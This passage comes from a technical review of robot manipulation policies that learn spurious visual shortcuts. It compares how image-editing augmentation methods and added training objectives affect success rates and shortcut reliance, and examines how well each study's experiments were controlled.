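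The edits therefore removed most of the shortcut in a test with real camera images, which is good evidence that π0 had not just learned to treat generated images differently. Adding the third task worked at least as well, although it kept the original pairing of bags and cameras. If the three tasks were equally common, it would lower the normalised value only to about 0.52, while perfect generated views would lower it to 0. The measure is therefore a poor guide to which remedy works better. One likely reason is that the paper task makes the policy rely on the instruction, since each camera now appears with two different tasks. It also added real demonstrations, while the generated views were imperfect. With ten trials per condition, the difference between 0 and 0.15 could also be chance.

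Xing and colleagues also edited objects. They trained π0 on 20 demonstrations with a banana on a yellow tablecloth, filmed by the left camera, and 20 with a watermelon and no tablecloth, filmed by the right camera. Each demonstration had only one fruit on the table. The edits replaced that fruit with the other one at the same spot, so the recorded movement still led to the target, and added the original fruit elsewhere as a distractor. In the test, both fruits were on the table, and the instruction named the one that had not been demonstrated in that setting.

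Training on the edited scenes lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. A similar experiment in SIMPLER used the scenes from the spoon-and-coke failure. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 242 successful simulated runs, about half from each scene, and the shortcut score fell from 1.0 to 0.68. They did not measure task success in either experiment because their cut-and-paste edits were simple.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from breaking the link between fruit and setting. The original demonstrations never showed two fruits at once, so the policy never had to choose between them. The edited demonstrations did show two, and this change alone could have taught the policy to use the instruction. A comparison policy trained on edits that added a second fruit but kept each target in its original setting would have separated the two effects. The experiment also changed the camera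 and the tablecloth together, so it cannot show which of them π0 had relied on.

### Varied data compared with other training methods

Varied images alone may not be enough to discourage the shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared training on altered images alone with DILL, a method that adds a training objective.

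DILL first trains two video encoders on recordings altered with changes such as new camera angles, replaced backgrounds, different lighting, blur and sensor noise. The task encoder learns to give similar outputs for the same clip under two different alterations, and the domain encoder learns to do so for different clips under the same alteration. A further loss term discourages overlap between the two encoders' outputs. DILL then freezes both encoders and trains the policy. During this training, the policy has to predict the task encoder's output for the next few frames, and the loss discourages the policy's representation of the current image from containing what the domain encoder captures.

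The test follows Xing and colleagues' design. Five LIBERO tasks appear in training only from camera angles between 10° and 25°, and the other five only from 55° to 70°. At test time, the two groups swap angle ranges. The shortcut degree is the share of trials in which the robot carries out a task associated with the camera angle instead of the instructed task. The researchers also tested the policies from an unfamiliar angle midway between the two ranges.

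| Training | Success, trained pairing | Success, midway angle | Success, swapped pairing | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behavioural cloning | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| With altered data | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| With altered data and ordinary prediction of future frames | 76% | 24% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

Training on altered data alone raised success on the trained pairings by 14 points but barely reduced the shortcut. DILL almost eliminated the shortcut, even without predicting future frames. The version without this prediction had a shortcut degree of 3%, but its success rate on the trained pairings was only 50%.

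This is consistent with Xing and colleagues' results because Kim and colleagues altered different data. They altered a large, separate set of pretraining recordings, then fine-tuned the policy on unaltered LIBERO demonstrations in which camera angle and task were perfectly correlated. Xing and colleagues instead edited the demonstrations that contained the link. The DILL study therefore shows that varied pretraining does little to stop a policy from learning a shortcut during fine-tuning, so editing the fine-tuning data is even more important. It does not show how well editing the LIBERO demonstrations would have worked without the added objective.

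A low shortcut degree also does not mean that a policy understands its instructions. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, DILL averaged 69.1% success under four kinds of visual change. When the benchmark changed the language of the instructions, DILL's success fell from 81.6% to 2.9%, while OpenVLA-OFT still reached 70.5%.

Chen and colleagues propose *Causal-ACT*, a method meant to make the policy ignore irrelevant inputs without varying the images. It builds on ACT, a policy that predicts a sequence of movements at once. An image encoder converts the camera picture into 153,600 numbers, and the program sets a random half of them to zero in each training step. After training, it runs the policy with different subsets of the numbers, uses the rewards to estimate which numbers help, and settles on the best subset.

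The task was the simulated cube transfer with six other cubes on the table. Ordinary ACT succeeded in 89% of trials with the six cubes present and 23% without them. Causal-ACT succeeded in 96% with them and 82% without them. Choosing the numbers at random gave 48% without the cubes, so the gain came partly from training with missing inputs and partly from the search. The search also requires running the policy and scoring the results, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

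Chen and colleagues compared this with randomised distractors. They trained ACT on new simulated demonstrations with one to six extra cubes in varying positions and colours. Success without any extra cubes depended heavily on how many cubes the training scenes contained:

- 34% when every scene had six cubes
- 48% when 69% of scenes had six
- 61% when 49% of scenes had six
- 91% when each number from one to six was equally common

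Randomisation beat learned input selection only when the training scenes included many nearly empty tables. With the cubes in random positions, ACT could no longer use them as fixed landmarks, but its success remained low. Much of the original drop therefore probably came from the unfamiliar sight of an empty table rather than a learned dependence on the cubes. Chen and colleagues measured only success, so they could not separate these two causes.

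### Testing whether the shortcut itself has gone

More demonstrations of the same kind can raise a policy's success while barely reducing its reliance on a shortcut. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) show this in *PerturBot*, using π0.5 on a real robot that puts a named object into a named container. They also trained a version on wrist-camera images edited to include a plausible distractor away from the path of the grasp. To test reliance, they placed a distractor in the wrist camera's view and counted how often the robot went for it instead of the named object.

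| Training | Task success | Went for the distractor | GroundFscore (visual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 0.28 |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 0.29 |
| Edited wrist-camera images | 52% | 36% | 0.51 |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 0.16 |

Each success rate comes from 50 trials and has a margin of error of 12 to 14 points, so the first three are hard to tell apart. The edits' effect on distractor failures is much clearer. Noise, cropping and other generic alterations only reduced these failures to 60%, which suggests that the inserted objects caused most of the drop achieved with the edits. As *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes, more data reduces reliance on a shortcut only when it introduces the relevant variation.

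Removing the wrist camera produced the fewest distractor failures and the worst policy. In a separate test, this policy chose the named object only 48% of the time, against 88% for the original. A test of correction therefore needs a positive control as well, and GroundFscore includes one. Liu and colleagues edit an input in a way that should leave the action alone, and call the average relative change in the action R. They then make an edit that should change the action by a known amount, and call the share of that change that the policy makes S. With both values limited to between 0 and 1, the score is

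GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

If a policy moves 20% when it should not move and makes 60% of the required changes, R = 0.2, S = 0.6 and GF = 0.69. A policy that always outputs the same action has R = 0 and S = 0, so its GF is 0. Across 36 trained policies, GF had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the absence of shortcut failures, compared with 0.31 for task success. The policies all came from the same project and handled similar tasks, so GF may predict failures less well elsewhere.

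The most direct test of correction is to break the pairing of cue and task used in training and record which task the robot attempts. A useful comparison is an unfamiliar condition that was paired with neither task, such as the midway camera angle in the DILL study. At that angle, the ordinary policy's success fell from 68% to 22% without any swap of the pairings, so unfamiliarity alone could explain much of a drop under a swap. The test also has to change the specific cue being studied, because a policy that has learned to ignore one cue may still depend on another.

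Comparing a policy trained on edits with one trained on unedited recordings also mixes the effect of breaking the link between cue and action with the effects of more data, more variety and exposure to artefacts. One could instead train two policies on the same number of edited frames with the same generated backgrounds, where both tasks share all the backgrounds in the first policy's data but each task has its own half in the second's. If the first policy has a much lower shortcut score on swapped real scenes, breaking the link must be responsible. If both improve equally, the edits have only made the policy more robust in general. Xing and colleagues' run with ten camera viewpoints comes closest to this design, but it used rendered views and also changed the number of viewpoints.

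Edited images used to test the policy should come from a different generator than the training edits. The policy may have learned to ignore backgrounds only in images that contain traces of the first generator. It would then pass every test made with that generator but fail at a real tabletop. Testing with a second generator is more likely to reveal this problem, although generators of the same type may leave similar traces.

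Tests in physical scenes can settle whether the link is broken, because those scenes contain no traces of editing. In one of the clearest such tests, Kim and colleagues used demonstrations in which the robot handled red targets only under the left camera view and blue targets only under the right. They then swapped the views and left the instructions unchanged. The ordinary policy acted on the wrong-coloured target in 47.2% of trials and followed the instruction in 29.7%. DILL never chose the wrong colour and followed the instruction in 80.2%. A version of DILL that used the current task encoding instead of a prediction did about equally well. The researchers did not test a policy trained on altered data without DILL's added objective, so that objective's contribution on the real robot remains unknown.

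Such tests need enough trials to support a claim that the shortcut is gone. If a robot makes no shortcut errors in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 17%. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take more than 70 trials with no such errors.

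## How much better do robots perform after training on edited scenes?

Teams that train robots on edited scenes usually measure how often the robot completes its task, not how often it errs by relying on the wrong visual cue. They record demonstrations in one place, edit the images, and test the robot somewhere that looks different. A higher success rate there is useful, but the edits may not be the only cause. The policy trained without them may have had less data or less training, or the test scenes may closely resemble the edited ones. The robot may also have become worse in the original scene, which only a test there would reveal.

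### The first systems

Mandi, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022) believed *CACTI* was the first work to apply a ready-made image generator to robot recordings. A person guided a Franka arm by hand five times through each of ten tasks with toy kitchen objects, such as dragging a mug and opening a toaster oven. The arm then replayed every movement 20 times, and the person rearranged the other objects for each replay. This produced 100 real recordings per task. Stable Diffusion added more objects to the white tabletop in the images, and one policy learned all ten tasks.

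In tests with reshuffled distractors, some of them new, the policy trained on edited scenes succeeded about 30% of the time. Policies trained with only random crops and colour changes to the images did 15 to 20 percentage points worse. The comparison is fair because both kinds of policy learned from the same demonstrations. The edits helped even though a person had already rearranged the real scene many times. But the main results are averages without trial counts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

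In *GenAug*, Chen, Kiami and colleagues (2023) used far fewer recordings. Their robot arm moved objects with a suction gripper, so each demonstration was two points that a person clicked on an overhead image. They recorded ten demonstrations for each of ten tasks, all at one table, and made 100 edited versions of each demonstration. The edits changed the table, the distractors, and the texture or shape of the task objects.

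The robot succeeded in 85% of 100 trials in new environments. Its success rate was lower with a new receptacle (52%) or a new object to pick up (45%). These trials did not include a policy trained without edits. To compare policies trained with and without edits, Chen and colleagues gave each policy images of new real scenes and checked the points it predicted, without moving the robot.

| New element, 50 scenes each | Correct points without edits | Correct points with edits |
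|---|---|---|
| Environment | 38% | 80% |
| Receptacle | 8% | 54% |
| Object to pick up | 10% | 46% |

The 80% figure comes from the paper's text, but its results for the ten tasks average 90%. The gain is large either way. The percentages with edits are also close to the robot's success rates, which suggests correct points are a reasonable substitute for real trials with this gripper.

ROSIE, from Yu and colleagues, started from a much stronger policy. RT-1 had already learned from about 130,000 real demonstrations, but none involved putting something in a sink. The researchers edited the images from 779 episodes of the robot putting a can into a top drawer, replacing the drawer with a metal sink. They trained RT-1 further on equal parts original and edited data. In a real kitchen with a metal sink, the new policy succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, four with a Coke can and two with a Pepsi can.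 The original RT-1 failed all ten and could not locate the can.

With only ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but the rise from zero is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause of the rise is less clear, because the original RT-1 had received neither the extra training nor the new instruction, and the test scene was the kind the edits depicted. The edit also gave the robot a new destination, so the result concerns learning a new task rather than ignoring a misleading cue.

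Yu and colleagues separated the effect of edited images from the effect of new instructions. They edited 1,309 episodes of a robot picking up a green chip bag so that it seemed to pick up a microfibre cloth. They then trained one version of RT-1 on the edited images with new instructions, and another on the original images with the same new instructions. In 20 trials per policy with real cloths, the original RT-1 succeeded 25% of the time, the version with only new instructions 30%, and the version with edited images 75%. Most of the gain came from the edited images. In an easier test, moving an object near an unfamiliar container, the three policies scored 86%, 78% and 94% over 50 trials each. RT-1 could already do this task, which left less room for improvement.

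### New backgrounds

Yu and colleagues also edited 1,222 episodes of a robot picking up a can, adding colourful tablecloths or a sink. In tests with real tablecloths and sinks, the original RT-1 succeeded in 33% of trials and the policy trained further on the edited episodes succeeded in 71%, with 80 trials per policy. The comparison again gave the edits an advantage, because the original RT-1 had no further training and the test scenes resembled the edited ones.

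The comparison was more even in the RoboEngine experiments, published in March 2025. Yuan and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of folding a towel and 100 of putting a computer mouse on a pad, all in one scene. They edited each demonstration once and trained on the edited copies instead of the originals. The policies trained with and without edits therefore had the same number of demonstrations, the same movements and the same number of passes through the data. Training for both also included ordinary crops and colour changes.

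The robot then worked in completely new scenes, four for the towel and two for the mouse, with eight trials in each. It folded the towel in 69% of trials after training on edited scenes and in 16% after training without them. It put the mouse on the pad in 7 of 16 trials with the edited training scenes and in none without them. All the tables were between 73 and 76 cm high, so the tests changed how the scene looked but hardly changed the movement required.

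The reported average success rate rose from 15.6% to 60.9%, but this figure mixes completed tasks with successful grasps. For completed tasks alone, the average over the two tasks rose from 8% to 56%. The paper's claimed improvement of more than 200% refers to a graded behaviour score, which rose from 0.20 to 0.62 out of 1. The success criterion was also lenient, since a towel counted as folded once the overlap exceeded a third of the maximum.

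Additional edited copies helped less and less. In three of the towel scenes, the average score out of 6 was 1.6 without edits, 3.6 with one edited copy of each demonstration, 4.2 with two and 4.4 with six. Yuan and colleagues kept the amount of training similar. A mixture of one original and one edited copy scored 4.0, so keeping the originals was no better than adding a second edited copy in these new scenes.

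RoboAug (February 2026) has the largest set of physical tests. Wang and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks per robot, such as putting corn in a pot or stacking bowls. They added 250 copies with edited backgrounds to each set of 50 and trained a separate policy for every task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of policy on the original demonstrations alone and on 250 copies made with GenAug's method. They tested the policies on ten unfamiliar backgrounds, with 20 trials per configuration.

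| Training | UR-5e | AgileX |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 21% | 17% |
| With GenAug edits | 40% | 39% |
| With RoboAug | 68% | 70% |

The GenAug baseline received as many edited copies as RoboAug, but it differed slightly from the original system. GenAug's designers labelled the object masks by hand, while Wang and colleagues used automatic masks from a general-purpose detector. Poorer masks may explain part of the difference in performance between GenAug and RoboAug.

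The success rates also depend heavily on the choice of backgrounds. On the task of putting corn in a pot, RoboAug's success rate fell from 90% with the ten backgrounds to 54% with a larger set of 170. GenAug's fell from 48% to 37%, so RoboAug's lead shrank from 42 points to 17. The edits mostly imitated wood and stone, while the larger set included intricate patterns, and both methods did worse on those.

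### Separating RoboAug's edits from its training loss

Besides editing images, RoboAug adds a contrastive loss, a training objective that compares the features the policy's image encoder extracts from different images. For each training image, the program makes versions that show a single task object or other relevant region and are black everywhere else. The loss trains the encoder to produce similar features for the same object in different images and dissimilar features for different objects. RoboAug also adds a small attention module that weights parts of the image, both during training and when the robot is running.

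Wang and colleagues measured the two parts separately in two sets of real trials. Both sets changed the background, lighting and distractors at the same time. One set used three tasks, each on a different robot, and the other used two tasks with 20 trials each.

| Training | Three tasks | Two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 13% | 15% |
| Contrastive loss only | 21% | 33% |
| Edits only | 46% | 55% |
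| Edits and contrastive loss | 56% | 68% |

The edits alone raised success by 33 and 40 points. Adding the loss raised it by another 10 and 13 points, so most of the improvement over unedited training comes from the edits.

On the three tasks, GenAug's edits without the loss reached 34%, 12 points below RoboAug's edits alone and 22 points below the full RoboAug system. The loss therefore accounted for nearly half of RoboAug's lead over GenAug in that test. Wang and colleagues did not separate the effects of the edits and the loss in the test on ten backgrounds, so the 28-point lead on the UR-5e should not count as a measure of better editing.

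The method improved even π0, an extensively pretrained policy, raising its average success on two tasks with the humanoid robot Tian Gong 2.0 from 28% to 65%. This version of the method also used the contrastive loss, so the experiment does not show how much the edits alone would help a pretrained policy.

### Different distractors

Distractor edits produced smaller gains than background edits in the ROSIE study. Yu and colleagues added extra coke cans to images from 615 episodes in which a robot picked up a coke can. With several real cans on the table, success rose from 33% to 37% over 27 trials, a difference of one success. They also added objects to the drawer in episodes where the robot put a chip bag away. Success in a cluttered drawer rose from 38% to 55% over 40 trials, but nearly all of the gain came from one of the four bags. Success with the brown bag rose from 2 to 8 of 10 trials,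 while success with the other three bags rose from 13 to 14 of 30.

NICE, published in November 2025, edits nothing but distractors. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues fine-tuned π0 for four skills: picking up an object, moving one object near another, putting one on another, and stacking two. The base data contained 42 demonstrations per skill with only the target objects in view. They trained one policy on these alone and three others on the base data plus one of the following:

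- nine real scenes per skill, each with eight distractors
- 54 edited samples per skill, made from those nine scenes by removing, restyling or replacing distractors
- a much larger collection of real cluttered scenes, with 45 demonstrations for each skill and level of clutter

The researchers then tested each policy in 216 real scenes containing 0 to 16 distractors. They also recorded how often the arm touched a distractor and how often it reached for the wrong object.

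| Training data | Success | Collisions | Reached for the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| Base and nine real cluttered scenes per skill | 53% | 22% | 16% |
| Base and edited scenes | 64% | 15% | 10% |
| Base and large real collection | 65% | 27% | 14% |

Training on nine real scenes per skill was enough to halve the rate of reaching for the wrong object. Compared with training on these unedited scenes, training on the edited ones reduced wrong reaches by a further 6 percentage points and collisions by 7. With 216 trials per policy, both differences are about as large as their margins of error. The 11-point gain in success rate is slightly larger than its margin of about 9 points.

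The policies were also trained on unequal amounts of data, because the edited set contained six times as many samples as the nine scenes it came from. Training a policy on those nine scenes repeated six times would have shown whether any difference in performance came from the new distractors or only from the greater weight on cluttered scenes.

Training on the large real collection matched training on the edited data in overall success, but results differed by skill. The real data did better on simple picking, at 80% against 67%. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues point out that their edits never move the target, so they add no new grasping positions. For putting one object on another, the edited data did slightly better, at 63% against 58%, and the arm hit distractors in 26% of trials, compared with 54% for the real data. Success rates don't show this difference in collisions, because a trial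 still counted as a success if the arm touched a distractor but completed the task.

Training on edited scenes also helped a model that only has to find the target. The researchers fine-tuned RoboPoint, a vision-language model that marks points where a robot could grasp, with and without edited scenes. Adding the edited scenes raised the share of points on the target from 33% to 48% in scenes with one or two objects, and from 20% to 41% in scenes with 11 to 15 objects.

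The policy trained on removal, restyling and replacement edits together, so it is not known which type helped the robot most. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues compared the three only by appearance. They changed real objects on the table, photographed the results, and measured how closely the set of edited images matched the set of photographs. Restyled images were the least realistic by this measure, but restyling keeps an object's outline and position, which may make it safer for training. Finding out which type helps most would require training a separate policy on each, with equal numbers of edits, and testing all three policies in the same real scenes.

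### Which cue did the policies stop using?

CACTI, GenAug, ROSIE, RoboEngine and RoboAug all show better performance, but none shows which cue the policy stopped using. Two of them may have had no shortcut to remove, because Chen and colleagues recorded their demonstrations in a single scene, as did Yuan and colleagues. A background that never changes gives no information about which movement is correct, so it cannot be a shortcut in the sense used here. The policies trained without edited scenes may have failed because the new scenes were out-of-distribution, or because the policies had used something fixed, such as the edge of the table, as a landmark.

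RoboAug's policies also improved under conditions that the edits did not target. The edits changed only the background, but with ten distractors on the table, average success rose from 22% to 57% on the UR-5e and from 16% to 51% on the AgileX. Under 20 new lighting conditions, RoboAug opened a pot and put corn inside in 75% of trials, compared with 30% for GenAug. The policies seem to have become more robust in general, rather than just stopped relying on one particular cue, though the contrastive loss also contributed to these gains.

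Wang and colleagues also present heatmaps of the image regions that most influence the policy's features. With the contrastive loss, these regions concentrate around the grasp instead of spreading over the background and distractors. This comparison is about the loss, not the edits, and it doesn't show that changing a highlighted region would change the robot's movement.

Before training on the edited scenes, RT-1 had seen only drawers that were empty at the start of the ROSIE study's cluttered-drawer task. Yu and colleagues suggest that it took an object already in the drawer as a sign that the task was finished. If so, the policy should have stopped immediately in many of its failed trials, and training on the edited scenes should have made this rarer. They report how often it succeeded but not how often it stopped early, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

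NICE comes closest to measuring a change in what the policy responds to, because it measures how often the policy makes a specific mistake, reaching for the wrong object. The base demonstrations showed only the target objects, so a policy could learn to pick one up without telling it apart from distractors. Adding distractors made that distinction necessary. The lower rate of wrong reaches suggests that the policy became better at recognising its target, but it doesn't show which features of the distractors had misled it.

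### Performance in the original scene

Training a policy on many edited scenes could make it perform worse in the original one. This is especially worth checking for RoboEngine, since most of its policies never saw an unedited image during training, but Yuan and colleagues tested them only in new scenes. The main results for CACTI, GenAug, ROSIE and RoboAug also give no separate success rate for the unedited training scene, so it is unclear how much of the gap between familiar and new scenes the edits closed. A 69% success rate at folding towels in new scenes would be excellent if the robot managed 70% at the original table, but much less impressive if it managed 95% there.

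The NICE tests included scenes without distractors, like those in the base demonstrations. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues found that the edits helped most in more crowded scenes, but the averages above combine all levels of clutter.

ROSIE provides one direct comparison, though for a model that judges whether a task has succeeded, not a policy that performs it. Yu and colleagues edited 22,764 episodes by adding chip bags and soda cans to drawers. They measured the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its reported successes that were real with the share of real successes it found. Training on the edited episodes raised the score on cluttered drawers from 0.19 to 0.57 and left it unchanged at 0.66 on familiar scenes. Training on edited images therefore doesn't have to reduce performance on familiar ones, but this may not hold for policies, because controlling an arm requires more precision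 than judging a result.

### The results side by side

The rows below follow the order in which the studies appear above. The studies used different robots, tasks and test scenes, so a higher percentage in one row does not mean its editing method is better.

| Study | Edited content | Real demonstrations | Comparison policy | Result in changed scenes | Similarity of tests to edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
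| Mandi and colleagues, CACTI | Added objects | 10 tasks, 5 each, replayed 20 times | Same movements, crops and colour changes only | About 30%, 15 to 20 points above comparison | Reshuffled and new distractors |
| Chen and colleagues, GenAug | Task objects, distractors and background | 10 tasks, 10 each | Same demonstrations without edits | Correct points in new environments: 38% to 80%; robot success with edits: 85% | Varied real environments and objects |
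| Yu and colleagues, ROSIE, sink | Drawer turned into sink | 779 edited episodes, plus RT-1 data | RT-1 without further training | 0% to 60%, 10 trials per policy | Very close |
| Yu and colleagues, ROSIE, tables | Tablecloths and sinks | 1,222 edited episodes, plus RT-1 data | RT-1 without further training | 33% to 71%, 80 trials per policy | Very close |
| Yuan and colleagues, RoboEngine | Background | 50 for towel, 100 for mouse | Same number of demonstrations and passes | Towel: 16% to 69%, 32 trials; mouse: 0% to 44%, 16 trials | Six real scenes, edits of many kinds |
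| Wang and colleagues, RoboAug | Background, with an added loss | 5 tasks per robot, 50 each | Originals only, or equal number of GenAug edits | UR-5e: 21% to 68%, GenAug 40%; AgileX: 17% to 70%, GenAug 39% | Edits mostly wood and stone, ten unfamiliar test backgrounds |
| Pakdamansavoji and colleagues, NICE | Distractors | 4 skills, 42 each, plus 9 cluttered scenes to edit | Base data and the 9 unedited scenes | 53% to 64%, 216 trials per policy | Edits from scenes with 8 distractors, tests with 0 to 16 |

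## Do the edits need to look realistic, and what does realism cost?

Edited backgrounds that all tasks share equally break the link between background and action, whether they show kitchens or television static. However, Yuan and colleagues argue that, in theory, a robot does better the more its training backgrounds resemble the place where it will work, which would favor realistic images of kitchens and offices for robots that work there.

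### Random textures and generated rooms

The GreenAug experiments of 2024 compared the two directly. Teoh and colleagues used a Franka arm for eight tasks, such as opening a drawer, sweeping coffee beans and stacking cups, and collected 50 demonstrations of each in a green-screen room and 50 in an ordinary living room. They tested the policies in three new rooms, with 25 trials per room, and kept the objects in the same places relative to the robot so that only the appearance changed.

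The published averages for the first three methods below include policies trained in the living room, while the three GreenAug variants could use only the green-screen recordings. The third column excludes the living-room policies to make the comparison fairer.

| Training images | New rooms, published average | New rooms, green-screen recordings only | Green-screen room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 55% | 60% | 96% |
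| Random colour changes and shifts | 70% | 77% | 94% |
| Generated backgrounds, automatic masks | 75% | 82% | 91% |
| Random textures on the green screen | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Generated backgrounds on the green screen | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| Background blacked out by a learned mask | 58% | 58% | 93% |

The 65% gain that Teoh and colleagues report for random textures is a relative figure. Success rose from 55% to 91%, or 36 percentage points, and the gap is 31 points if both policies learn from green-screen recordings. Random textures still did clearly better, and each figure in the third column is based on 600 trials. In the original room, the policy trained with random textures matched the one trained on unedited images, even though its training images showed textures where the green had been.

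The result is weaker evidence against realism than it seems. The generated backgrounds came from prompts for five kinds of room, while the textures came from a set of 5,771. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the textures did better because their colours and patterns varied more. The generator was also poor at producing sensible backgrounds for the wrist cameras.

The researchers built the method with automatic masks themselves, to stand in for CACTI, GenAug and ROSIE. ROSIE uses proprietary models, GenAug works only on tabletops, and the CACTI paper doesn't explain how it gets its object masks. In one published example, the substitute treated the gripper as background and painted over it. The substitute's 75% therefore doesn't measure how well the three original systems would have done.

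A later experiment by Yuan and colleagues gave every editing method the same robot segmentation model. The table combines their towel and mouse tasks.

| Background in the training images | Tasks completed in 48 trials | Editing time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | None |
| Original, with five irrelevant objects repainted | 11 | 3.90 s |
| Generated scene that ignores the robot and objects | 23 | 1.91 s |
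| Random photograph | 23 | 0.97 s |
| Random texture | 24 | 0.97 s |
| Generated scene fitted to the robot and objects (RoboEngine) | 29 | 2.17 s |

Generated scenes did no better than random photographs or textures unless they fitted the objects in front of them. With fitted scenes, the robot completed five more tasks than with textures, but with 48 trials per method this difference could easily be chance. Repainting a few objects was the slowest method and helped least. Yuan and colleagues point out that it often changed only a small part of the image.

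### What kind of variety helps

Teoh and colleagues also compared three sets of textures, each with 5,771 images, on two of their tasks. Each success rate below comes from 150 trials in new rooms. Entropy measures how unpredictable the texture is, so a single flat colour has zero entropy.

| Texture | Entropy | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% |
| Solid colours | 0 bits | 65% |
| Perlin noise, a cloudy computer-generated pattern | 4.45 bits | 66% |
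| Textures from an earlier robot-learning dataset | 6.81 bits | 87% |

Teoh and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that more random textures work better, because Perlin noise had much higher entropy than solid colours but did no better. The third set may have helped for another reason, such as containing a wider range of patterns. Solid colours alone accounted for 17 of the 39 points gained, which suggests that backgrounds don't have to look like rooms.

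Studies that train policies on rendered images instead of edited recordings suggest how much variety is enough. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), policies trained with realistic materials and varied lighting succeeded in 81–86% of trials on each part of the task in unfamiliar conditions. Using a tenth of the available materials reduced success by only 4–8%, while removing visual variation left it at 5–20%. A version modelled on older randomisation methods reached 66–70%. The paper attributes the remaining gap to modern rendering, but this rendering also provides more varied materials and lighting, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realism. *RoboRender* (2026) argues for realism more directly, saying that randomly coloured simulator frames are incoherent and still fail to match real materials and light.

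More variety can also make a policy worse. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) added a wider range of backgrounds and tabletops to 1,000 rendered demonstrations of putting a mug on a coffee maker. The success rate of the VLA π0-FAST dropped from 73.3% to 35.3%, and a second policy also got worse, possibly because a policy has to learn to ignore the variation as well as do the task, and the same amount of data and training may not be enough for both.

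Changing the task object is riskier than changing the background. Teoh and colleagues recorded a robot picking up a green cup and used chroma keying to replace the cup's surface with random textures or generate other objects in its place. They then tested the policies on real objects.

| Test objects | Unedited | Random textures | Generated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cups | 95% | 83% | 80% |
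| Two cans | 38% | 46% | 40% |
| Two cubes | 0% | 32% | 52% |
| One soft toy | 0% | 84% | 72% |
| Average over all eight objects | 45% | 61% | 62% |

Both kinds of edit helped the robot handle unfamiliar objects but made it worse with cups, perhaps because strong changes to the surface made the shape harder to recognise. Generated objects were no better than textures on average, but they did better on the cubes, possibly because the prompt asked for cubes among other objects.

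### Noise around the robot

If varied backgrounds don't have to look real, even noise might work. Tandon and colleagues tested noise as a baseline for Augmentron, their method, which renders the same generated surroundings in every camera view. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies training data. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,793 demonstrations of a robot setting a cup on its saucer, folding a towel or putting a flower in a vase.

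The baseline, called masked noise, copied every demonstration and altered everything in the image except the robot and task objects. Each copy received one of five treatments: coloured static, coarse pixels, heavy blur, blackout or random colour changes. The tests took place in the original scene, with added distractors, and with a reflective steel surface in place of the wooden one. Every figure below comes from 150 trials, 50 per task.

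| Training data | Steps | Data volume | Original scene | Distractors | Steel surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30,000 | 1× | 66.7% | 18.0% | 50.7% |
| Half real, half Augmentron | 30,000 | 1× | 76.7% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| All real, plus two Augmentron copies | 30,000 | 3× | 68.0% | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| All real, plus two Augmentron copies | 45,000 | 3× | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| All real, plus one RoboEngine copy | 45,000 | 2× | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
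| All real, plus one masked-noise copy | 45,000 | 2× | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

The first two rows are the best-controlled comparison. Both policies were trained on the same 1,793 sets of movements for the same number of steps, but one had edited images in half of its demonstrations. With distractors, that policy's success rate was 27 points higher, and it did better on all three tasks. On the steel surface, most of its advantage came from folding the towel, where it succeeded 94% of the time, against 54% for the other policy. In the original scene, it did better on average but worse with the cup (72% against 86%), a difference that could be due to chance.

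Among the policies trained for 45,000 steps, masked noise performed about as well as RoboEngine with distractors and better in the other two conditions. Noise may help because it makes the surroundings useless for predicting the action, so the policy has to rely on the robot and the task objects. But Tandon and colleagues did not train a policy on real data alone for 45,000 steps, so some of the difference between 18.0% and 52.0% with distractors may come from longer training.

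Augmentron had the highest average in all three conditions, but it also had more edited data, and its lead came largely from one task.

| Training, 45,000 steps | Task | Original scene | Distractors | Steel surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentron | Cup and towel | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| RoboEngine | Cup and towel | 76% | 73% | 59% |
| Masked noise | Cup and towel | 90% | 75% | 69% |
| Augmentron | Vase | 60% | 44% | 28% |
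| RoboEngine | Vase | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| Masked noise | Vase | 26% | 6% | 6% |

On the cup and towel, noise did better than Augmentron in the original scene, about as well with distractors, and somewhat worse on steel. Augmentron did much better on the vase. But Tandon and colleagues trained only one policy per task with each method, which is weak evidence that better surroundings caused the difference, because the vase results changed a great deal during training. With distractors, the policy trained with two Augmentron copies inserted the flower in 12% of trials after 30,000 steps and 44% after 45,000. The comparison also can't separate the effect of realism from that of consistency across cameras or the larger amount of data.

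### How much edited data to mix in

A team that edits its recordings also has to decide how many original images to keep. Teoh and colleagues varied the share of frames that received random textures and left the rest green. On two tasks in new rooms, success rose from 48% with no textured frames to 73% with a quarter or half of them textured, 77% with three quarters and 87% with all. Texturing a quarter of the frames therefore gave most of the benefit.

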